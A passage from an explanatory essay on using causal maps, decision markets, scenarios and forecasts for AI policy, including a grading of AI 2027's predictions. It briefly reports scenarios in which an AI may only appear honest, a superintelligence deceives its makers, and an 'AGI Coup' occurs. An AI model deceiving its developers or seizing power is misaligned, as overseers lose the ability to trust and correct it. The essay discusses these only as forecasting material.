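Dynomight then proposed a version that could lead to a bad choice. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market ends and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns the truth about coin B, so the market ends first half the time. Someone who buys B wins in 59 percent of cases, loses in 20.5 percent and otherwise gets a refund. A contract on B is therefore worth 59/79.5 of a dollar, or about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for A. B would still have the higher price if its chance of heads were only 44 percent. The organiser would then flip B instead of A, which has a 60 percent chance of heads, whenever the market ended before the truth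 came out.

Dynomight proves that no payout rule makes everybody bid what they believe as long as a low final price cancels the bets. Two traders may agree completely about what happens if the bet goes ahead but disagree about what would happen if the organiser cancelled it. Every payout rule gives them the same expected winnings, so they bid the same amount despite their different beliefs about the outcome.

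Hanson accepts that the prices mislead in both coin markets, but replies that this happens only when traders set a price, new information comes out, and then somebody decides. He proposes letting people with inside information trade and announcing the decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can run a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson adds that the distortion is rarely large enough to reverse the advice. But he bases this on hypothetical distributions of share values, which don't show how often it happens in real policy.

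The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that a decision needs causal estimates and that conditional prices can differ from them, but they differ over how easily a decision-maker can avoid the bad order of events. In the audit example, suppose the market opened after everyone knew whether near-misses had occurred. If they had, it would show a harm probability of 0.20 with the law and 0.30 without it. If they had not, the figures would be 0.05 and 0.10, so harm would be less likely with the law in either case. A company board that decides on a fixed date could probably arrange such a market. A legislature would find it harder, because it debates for months while incidents keep happening, and its members may attend secret briefings that traders have not heard.

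Traders may also care about the decision itself. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets a trader who knows everything can profit by making the worse option win. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that many schemes for rewarding honest forecasts assume experts have no stake in the decision. That assumption would be false for an audit law, since the people who know most about an AI system's dangers usually work for the company that would be audited.

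### Randomising, and asking directly

The most reliable fix is to make some decisions at random. In Dynomight's version, the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses freely, using the prices as advice. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. To make money, traders must then predict what each option would cause, because no hidden reasons influence the coin toss. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) reports a similar theoretical result, that a rule that always picks the action with the best forecast doesn't reliably reward honesty, but a rule that gives every action some chance of being picked can.

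A parliament is unlikely to decide an audit law at random, even one time in 20. Hanson suggests a less demanding scheme, in which an organisation randomly rejects about 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise have adopted. He acknowledges that this leaves the estimates for adopting a change exposed to bias. One of his readers asked whether the estimates for rejecting a change would improve either, unless the market counted only the random rejections. The reader seems to be right, because ordinary rejections have reasons behind them, and mixing them with the random ones would bring back the original problem.

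People also cannot randomise decisions that belong to someone else. A comment under *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* gives the example of someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple and wants a market on who would win, but cannot make Apple decide whether to sue by tossing a coin. A regulator could, however, randomise which developers it audits first. This would help show whether audits reduce near-misses at the audited companies, but the answer would be imprecise because there are so few leading developers, and it would not show the effect on rare disasters.

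Another option is to ask a forecaster for the causal effect directly, without a market. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the results, using papers released after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about five points on a test with a standard deviation of 100. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082.

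That impressive result transfers poorly to AI policy. Of the 39 papers Vivalt started with, 37 used a randomised design. In a randomised trial the experimenter decides who gets the treatment, so forecasting the trial's result means forecasting the treatment's effect. The two exceptions, on school phone bans and on buying sugary drinks with food aid, are closer to legislation, but researchers could still compare people the rules affected with people they didn't. A national audit law for a handful of AI companies would allow no such comparison, and forecasters would have few similar laws to learn from.

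A model trained only on observations can badly mispredict the effects of interventions. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested time-series forecasting models on two physical systems where ordinary control settings could be compared with random ones. The models predicted responses to an intervention that were two to five times too small. Further training on artificial examples of interventions closed 52 to 61 percent of the gap between the effects they inferred from ordinary data and from randomised data, and made their ordinary forecasts only 1 to 3 percent worse. Training can therefore partly correct the problem if suitable examples are available.

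FutureSearch sells a simpler approach, which it calls decision forecasts. Its AI forecaster receives the options and an instruction to imagine being "in the room with the decision maker", who will decide soon. It then forecasts the outcome separately for each option, including how other people would react. FutureSearch says that four conditions must hold:

- A specific person is making the decision.
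- That person supplies the background information.
- The decision will come soon.
- The decision is hard to reverse.

A foundation choosing whether to award none, part or all of a grant meets all four conditions. An audit law meets few of them, since hundreds of legislators may spend a year on it and can repeal it later. FutureSearch says that it doesn't have a general solution and that its method did not fix the training pause example. It bases its case on its forecaster's track record on ordinary forecasts and on how sensible the reasoning looks. A track record for causal forecasts would be much harder to build, because a foundation that awards a grant never sees what would have happened without it.

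### From a map to a plan

Even with these repairs, a planner still has to ask how a policy would act on the map. Minimal cut sets show which conditions a policy could remove to close every known route to the outcome. The planner also needs to ask which new arrows the policy would create. In the second audit map, the law gave developers a reason to use contractors, and this one extra arrow was enough to make an otherwise good law bad.

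If the planner doesn't know which map is right, she can test the policy under both. Imposing the law lowers the probability of harm by 0.075 under the first map and raises it by 0.03 under the second. Ignoring the cost of the audits, the law is worth having if the first map has at least a 29 percent chance of being right. She could also extend the audits to contractors, which might remove the arrow that makes the law harmful under the second map. Then she would no longer have to decide between the maps.

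The planner may prefer to act only if a warning appears. Suppose the harm would cost 100 and the audits cost 7, in the same units, and that the first map is right. Audits prevent expected harm worth 10 after near-misses, but only 5 without them. Auditing in every case therefore produces an average net gain of 0.5, while auditing only after near-misses produces 1.5. But waiting for a warning delays the audits. If they started so late that they prevented only two-thirds as much harm, they would cost slightly more than the harm they prevented, and it would be better to audit from the start.

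A trigger needs an observation, a threshold, an action and somebody with the authority to take it. Legislators can save time by passing the law in advance and having it take effect when the threshold is met. They also have to consider who reports the observation, because companies have a reason to mislabel near-misses if they know these will lead to audits.

RAND rehearses decisions like these in its "Day After AGI" exercises. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain that each scenario is both a crisis for US security or the economy and a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and participants diagnose what the crisis means. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says the centre has run hundreds of simulations. Such exercises could reveal, before a trigger is needed, that nobody in the room has the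 authority to act on it.

### Testing a policy in eight futures

Whole scenarios let planners test a policy against many conditions at once. RAND's best-known set on this subject is in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The scenarios differ in how many actors develop AGI and how it affects the balance of power.

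| Effect of AGI | Several actors in a close race | One actor in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| It strengthens the United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| It strengthens US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| It weakens both | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts before AGI arrives | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

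The method draws on assumption-based planning, which RAND described in 1993. The planner lists the assumptions a plan depends on, then chooses signposts that would show an assumption starting to fail. Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

In the first scenario, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United States and its allies put it to use faster and restrict their adversaries' access to chips, so their lead widens. The chip restrictions work because training the best models takes scarce equipment. Pavel and colleagues note that an unexpected breakthrough could make AGI much cheaper to develop, which might let development spread quickly to many actors. A planner who favours chip restrictions should therefore monitor the cost of training as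 a signpost and have another policy ready for The Wild Frontier scenario.

The eight futures are a demanding but incomplete test of a policy. Pavel and colleagues chose them for their impact, not their likelihood, and offer no policy recommendations. They interviewed mainly AI experts and warn that the scenarios may share those experts' blind spots. The two questions are also not independent, because governments' decisions affect how many actors can develop AGI. Most importantly, the report assumes that AGI is possible and will be transformative, so a policy could do well in all eight futures and still waste money if progress stalls.

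Other scenario sets can fill that gap. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also offers scenarios for testing policies, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. *AI Scenarios 2030*, built for the same use by the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six critical uncertainties into five narratives and deliberately leaves out any action by the UK government. This makes the test cleaner, because nobody could use a scenario that already included an audit law to find out what the law would add.

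Some planners look for measures that work in every future. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. Like the mitigative barriers in a bow-tie diagram, such measures help whatever the cause. But a measure that helps somewhat in every scenario may not help enough in any of them, so planners should check its effect in the worst scenario as well as the number of scenarios where it helps.

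### Writing the story in which the policy works

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, recommends testing a policy by writing a single detailed, plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether every company and government in the scenario is still acting in its own interest.

The project team found a fault in its own plans this way. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before AI systems surpassed the best human programmers. While writing the scene, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and the work changed their current policy priorities. On a causal map, the verification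 technology would be a missing precondition, which is easier to overlook when arguing for a treaty than when describing the week it takes effect.

A story can also show that a policy has little to do with the main danger. The project's example is legal liability for AI companies. In AI 2027, a company must choose between continuing with a system that may be misaligned and shutting it down, which would give the lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. Other proposals turn out to be slogans, such as "democratic" development of AGI with no account of who would do what. "Beat China" is similarly incomplete without a plan for what the winner would do with a one-year lead.

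The liability example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the result depends heavily on who chooses the story. In a story where the main danger is criminals misusing AI, the courts still work, and liability could make developers more careful. The project accepts this, and says that scrutiny suits grand plans better than modest improvements. Supporters of a modest policy can instead look for a story in which it matters, then ask how far that story departs from what they would usually expect.

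The test of self-interest has limits too. One reader objected that governments often act out of pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be less realistic than it looks. The AI Futures Project also warns that readers get stuck on details that don't matter, that busy officials would rather have a short list of principles, and that a writer can gloss over the hard part and come away more confident. The project thinks the greatest risk may be growing attached to one scenario, since even a forecaster's best guess may be unlikely. Passing the test is therefore only a minimum requirement. For the audit law, a writer would have to say who employs the auditors, what they can see, and what happens if they find something and the company disagrees.

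### Where regulators ask for risk models

So far these methods have been optional aids, but the European Union goes further. As Touzet and colleagues note, its code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models. The code dates from July 2025 and was still voluntary in late 2026. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and a company that refuses to sign must show this another way. The Act's duties for these developers are mandatory. They began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to fine developers from August 2026. The code leaves developers to define how much risk is acceptable and to justify their answer.

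Touzet and colleagues would give that decision to someone else. They compared how the nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries use risk models. The law often requires mature industries to produce such models, in line with international standards. All five industries combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the danger is. In aviation, for example, an airliner with two engines must be able to continue a take-off after one of them fails, even if the manufacturer can show that engines rarely fail.

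AI developers can rarely offer guarantees of the second kind, because they don't fully understand how neural networks work. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into provably safe AI systems. In the meantime, they suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with tolerances they set in advance before certifying a system for release. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of tolerances to policymakers, because how much risk a society should accept is not a technical question.

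The proposal separates the people who calculate the risk from the people who decide whether it is acceptable. It also relies heavily on the calculation. A developer that understated each of five probabilities by a third would lower their product by 87 percent, and none of the five changes would look dishonest on its own. Auditors could challenge the inputs, but there is no record of past events to check many of them against. Touzet and colleagues themselves stress that historical data is scarce, that developers keep much information private, and that laboratory tests are poor predictors of behaviour elsewhere. SaferAI released its own cyber models with advice not to base decisions on the exact figures.

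A fixed tolerance makes this uncertainty matter more. Suppose a regulator accepts a probability of harm of up to 0.15. On the first map, with the audit law, the probability is 0.125, so the developers pass. If the chance of near-misses were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the probability of harm would be 0.155 and they would fail. A company's permission to release its product would depend on which figure was right, and nobody could say that with confidence.

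Touzet and colleagues answer that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs, and that analysts should state the uncertainty openly and keep updating the models. They are right that a regulator who refuses to use numbers still has to decide, and will rely on a hunch that nobody can inspect. But the numbers are more dependable for some decisions than for others. On the first map, the audit law lowers the probability of harm by 0.05 to 0.10, whatever the chance of near-misses. A regulator could choose the law on that basis without knowing whether the total was above or below 0.15. An error in the arrows would overturn the choice, so auditors should examine the map before they argue about the figures.

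## How well pathway reasoning forecasts

After checking the arrows on a causal map, an auditor still needs to know how accurate forecasts based on such maps tend to be. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge chains of events and lists of causes. More recently, enough AI forecasts have come due to compare them with what happened.

### Why a longer story can seem more likely

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put a question to 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the other how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because every future that contains both an invasion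 and a suspension contains a suspension. Yet *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports average estimates of 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less.)

The same thing happened with a question about oil. Analysts put the probability of a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, but at 0.36 percent when the question also included a dramatic rise in oil prices.

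Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension, while the first group had to think of reasons unaided. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. The story may have made the second group's estimates too high, or the first group may have overlooked a real danger. A causal map can help forecasters notice routes they would have missed, but it can also make those routes seem more likely than they are.

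Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made fewer errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. They asked what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. About 65 percent of people gave the second group the higher figure, though it is part of the first. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 percent did. A forecaster could similarly imagine 100 futures, estimate in how many the pace of AI progress doubles, and then estimate in how many of those a particular chain of events caused it. The benefit may be smaller for forecasts, however, because the future happens only once and can't be counted like men in a survey.

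### Naming the routes changes the total

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation. People judge descriptions of events, and a description gets more weight when it brings more evidence to mind. If s(A) is the support for description A, then

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory adds that splitting A into separate routes A₁ and A₂ usually increases its support:

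s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one test, students gave an average probability of 58 percent that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32 to 53 percent when the question listed accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

Experts do this too. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) gave 52 doctors the same description of a patient. Each doctor estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living for one to ten years, or living longer than that. Exactly one of these must happen, but the average estimates added up to 164 percent. An analyst who asked a different specialist about each route to a loss of control, then added up their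 estimates, could expect the total to be too high as well.

The excess does not always occur. *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that naming unusual examples can lower the total. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease. So a map that names unusual routes to an outcome and groups the ordinary ones under "other" may make the outcome seem less likely than asking about it directly would. In the car-repair experiment, people similarly gave too little weight to the causes on the missing branches.

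Forecasters usually give an outcome a higher probability when they split it into alternative routes. Splitting one route into many steps lowers their estimate if they commit the multiple-stage fallacy. An analyst could therefore get a high or a low probability from the same beliefs, depending on how they draw the map.

Philip Tetlock, who ran long-term studies of political experts' predictions, also tested scenario exercises. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking specialists on Canada and Japan to estimate the probabilities of several futures and to work through scenarios of how each could come about. After the exercises, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over one. The effect was stronger among "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes usually forecast better, but they were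 also better at imagining how almost anything could happen.

Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100 percent doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with 70 percent for no change, 20 percent for one kind of upheaval and 10 percent for another. After reading vivid stories about the upheavals, she raises them to 50 and 40 percent but leaves no change at 70. The total is now 160 percent, and scaling it back to 100 lowers the probability of no change to 44 percent, although she has learned nothing new about the country. In Tetlock's exercises the upheavals mostly didn't happen, so the scenarios made the forecasts worse.

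### When breaking a problem into parts helps

The evidence for breaking problems up comes mainly from estimating quantities. An early study, *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975), included a question about how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Few people have any idea of the total, but they can make a reasonable guess at the number of families, the share with a Polaroid camera and the number of packs each of those families used, and then multiply.

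*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) examined when splitting an estimate into parts and multiplying them improves accuracy. In a reanalysis of two earlier studies, the method helped on nine problems where the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure of, but not on six problems without these features. New experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for 10 problems, showed the same pattern. On the easier problems, splitting often made the answers less accurate. *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) found that splitting improved neither the estimates nor how well people judged their own uncertainty.

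The results differ because the benefit of splitting an estimate into parts depends on how accurate a direct guess would be. Suppose that a guess at each of three parts is typically wrong by a factor of two, and that the errors are independent. Some of the errors cancel, so the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. That is much better than a direct guess that could be wrong by a factor of 100, but worse than one that is accurate to within a factor of two. If all three guesses are too high by a factor of two, the product is eight times too high.

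By this standard, splitting the problem looks promising for SaferAI's cyber models, since few people could guess the yearly damage from one type of attack. It is less obviously useful for estimating the probability that AI progress doubles by 2030. That probability has to lie between 0 and 1, and the errors in its parts are unlikely to be independent when the same forecaster estimates them all.

More recent studies have tested people and language models on tasks closer to causal mapping. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020), Cruz and colleagues gave some beginners software and guidance for building Bayesian networks, and gave others general training in reasoning about probability. The first group solved complicated problems much better. The problems supplied the relevant facts and had answers that a computer could calculate, so the study shows that a network helps people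 combine what they know, but it did not test whether they can work out what belongs in the network.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested 38 ways of instructing language models to forecast. Most made almost no difference. Mentioning base rates (how often similar events have happened before) helped slightly, while telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way made them clearly less accurate. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and an instruction in a prompt is very different from a properly built network. Still, a forecaster who uses language models to estimate the probabilities in a causal map shouldn't assume that a probabilistic style of reasoning will make the estimates more accurate.

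None of these studies randomly assigned some forecasters to draw a causal map and others not to, then scored both groups on real events. The conditional trees study did not do this either, and its scores are still untested.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

AI 2027 is a detailed causal story with dates, and its authors later graded its predictions themselves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including unreliable personal assistants that struggled to find users and coding agents that saved some professionals hours of work.

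| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Its lead over other US companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the project first averaged within each category. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete grew at either 66 or 104 percent of the predicted speed. The lower figure uses the graph the project originally published, which contained an error, and the higher one uses a typical run of the model behind the graph.

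In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of overall speed to between 70 and 90 percent. The calculation no longer included some older predictions, such as the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been especially slow, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI caught up with the scenario.

Another problem is that estimates of the starting point can change. The graders now think AI was speeding up AI research less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote the scenario. One of them explains in a comment on Second Thoughts that this revision is the main reason for the very low score on that measure. Suppose a scenario predicted that the speed-up would grow from 1.3 to 1.6 times, and later evidence shows that it grew from 1.1 to 1.4. The increase is as large as predicted, but measured from the original estimate of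 1.3, it is only a third as large.

The order of events held up well until the middle of 2026. The authors judge the scenario's section on early 2026, which covers the automation of coding, to be very accurate. In the next section, China's leaders merge the country's AI projects and prioritize computing power. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this had apparently not happened by August, although the predicted gap of about six months between Chinese and American models was roughly right.

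A later part of the scenario then seems to have happened early. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that if METR's findings about Anthropic are right, AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the scenario. In that case, events were behind the scenario on benchmarks but ahead of it on the acceleration that matters most to its plot, even though an intermediate event, China's change of policy, hadn't happened. The acceleration therefore wouldn't have depended on that event, and an analyst could remove it from the pathway.

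The finding also conflicted with the authors' forecasting model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. In August, Kokotajlo had become a little more confident because three ways of predicting when AI would automate coding gave nearly the same date. Such agreement is weak evidence when the methods share a model and the same person chooses the inputs.

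Naam reads the record very differently. He compares the scenario with OpenAI's records of its own research instead of with tests, and looks at the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than AI 2027 implied. Both readings could be right, because people might get much more done with agents that still fail at long tasks. The acceleration would then have come by a different route from the one the scenario describes.

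Kokotajlo had an earlier success with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his later co-authors, says he got almost everything right and lists the exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. This is an impressive record, but people remember the scenario because it did well. Judging the method fairly would require scoring every comparable scenario from 2021, including the forgotten ones.

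### How panels have done on single questions

Panels that forecast one measure at a time have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts that superforecasters and experts made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The tournament had 169 participants, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On three tests covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts had assigned average probabilities of 21 to 44 percent to the scores that AI reached, while superforecasters had assigned 7 to 20 percent.

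A later panel, also run by the institute, made the same mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews the forecasts he made as a member. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

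Participants in an AI Digest survey did better at forecasting benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the year-end results. The participants volunteered through social media and a newsletter, and most expected AI to advance quickly.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
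| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted AI's effects on the world less reliably than its test scores. They underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

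Causal reasoning seems to explain part of the forecasting error on Cybench. Some forecasters argued that a high score would suggest an ability to carry out cyberattacks, that this would bring a company unwelcome attention, and that companies would therefore avoid reporting high scores. Each step sounds reasonable, but high scores were published anyway. Other forecasters expected the test to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Extending it would have produced a more accurate forecast than either argument.

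### What a good score says about the map

A correct prediction supports one causal map over another only if the maps disagreed about it. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × P(result if map 1 is right) / P(result if map 2 is right)

One map might have AI systems driving their own improvement, while another has human researchers and more chips driving it. If a certain benchmark score has a probability of 0.8 under the first map and 0.7 under the second, reaching it multiplies the odds in favour of the first map by only 1.14. If a sudden acceleration in AI progress without faster growth in computing power has a probability of 0.3 under the first and 0.05 under the second, seeing one multiplies those odds by six. A grader who counts each result as one correct prediction loses most of this information.

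The AI Digest survey suggests that benchmark scores usually don't show whose timeline for advanced AI is right. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains how this can happen. Lifland expects advanced AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, but they disagree about how much the benchmarks mean rather than how fast the scores will rise, so correct benchmark forecasts would not settle their disagreement.

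A forecast can also predict the right outcome for the wrong reason. Someone who predicted in 2024 that Anthropic's progress would double because the company would add computing power faster could now claim success, even though METR ruled out that cause. To grade the map, an analyst must check the intermediate nodes, just as the fire experts had to check that the short-circuit happened and that the stove did not overturn.

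A forecast broken into separate inputs is useful even when its answer is wrong, because readers can trace the error more precisely than if the forecast were only a date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when AI would transform the world had separate inputs for spending, the price of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. A retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that she was close on the first two. But algorithms improved by about 200 percent a year, not the 30 percent she assumed. Over five years, that compounds to a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one. Her main source had measured progress on an easy image-recognition task, where most of the simple gains had already been made.

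Some nodes are hard to grade. AI 2027 says that the developers of its fictional AI cannot tell whether the system is honest or has only learned to look honest. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario, it gave no verdict on this passage. One reader points out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The scenario also predicts that a superintelligence will deceive its makers, but those events are still in the future, and an accurate forecast of 2025 revenue provides little evidence about them.

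How the graders use the results also deserves caution, because they assume that every part of the scenario slows by the same proportion. In February they concluded that at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, its final acceleration would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the links in a causal map can slow by different amounts. Research might run late while a power station opens on time, and the next US presidential election will take place in November 2028 whatever happens to AI. If events change order, one may occur before its preconditions are in place, and the rest of the scenario may not follow.

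### The argument over single detailed scenarios

Critics of scenarios like AI 2027 worry that one vivid future will make readers neglect other possible futures. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) provides experimental support for this concern. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others that Gerald Ford had. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did, although neither had learned anything new about the candidates.

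Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as written, just as adding steps to a pathway does. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that they chose to be concrete although this meant showing only one of many possible futures. Lifland, a co-author, says in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

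Proponents' best argument for detailed scenarios is that detail exposes assumptions. For example, writing the project's treaty scene revealed that nobody had the technology to verify the treaty. Detail also made the grading possible. A forecast that AI would "advance rapidly" in 2025 would have passed whatever happened, and grading it would not have tested the estimates of research speed-up or of one company's lead over another.

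Readers can still mistake the scenario's title for a prediction, which would make them far more confident in that date than its authors were. In November 2025 the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If a forecaster gives 5 percent to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028 and 12 percent to 2029, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 25 percent and the median is 2029.

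*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) found that people who explain how one outcome could happen become less biased towards it if they then explain another plausible outcome, even one that isn't its opposite. AI 2027 has two endings, but both start from roughly the same premises, including the automation of AI research. They help a reader think about what to do once AI progress starts to accelerate. Someone who wants to know whether it will accelerate should also read a story in which it doesn't, such as The Plateau, and write down a probability for each story before looking for evidence.
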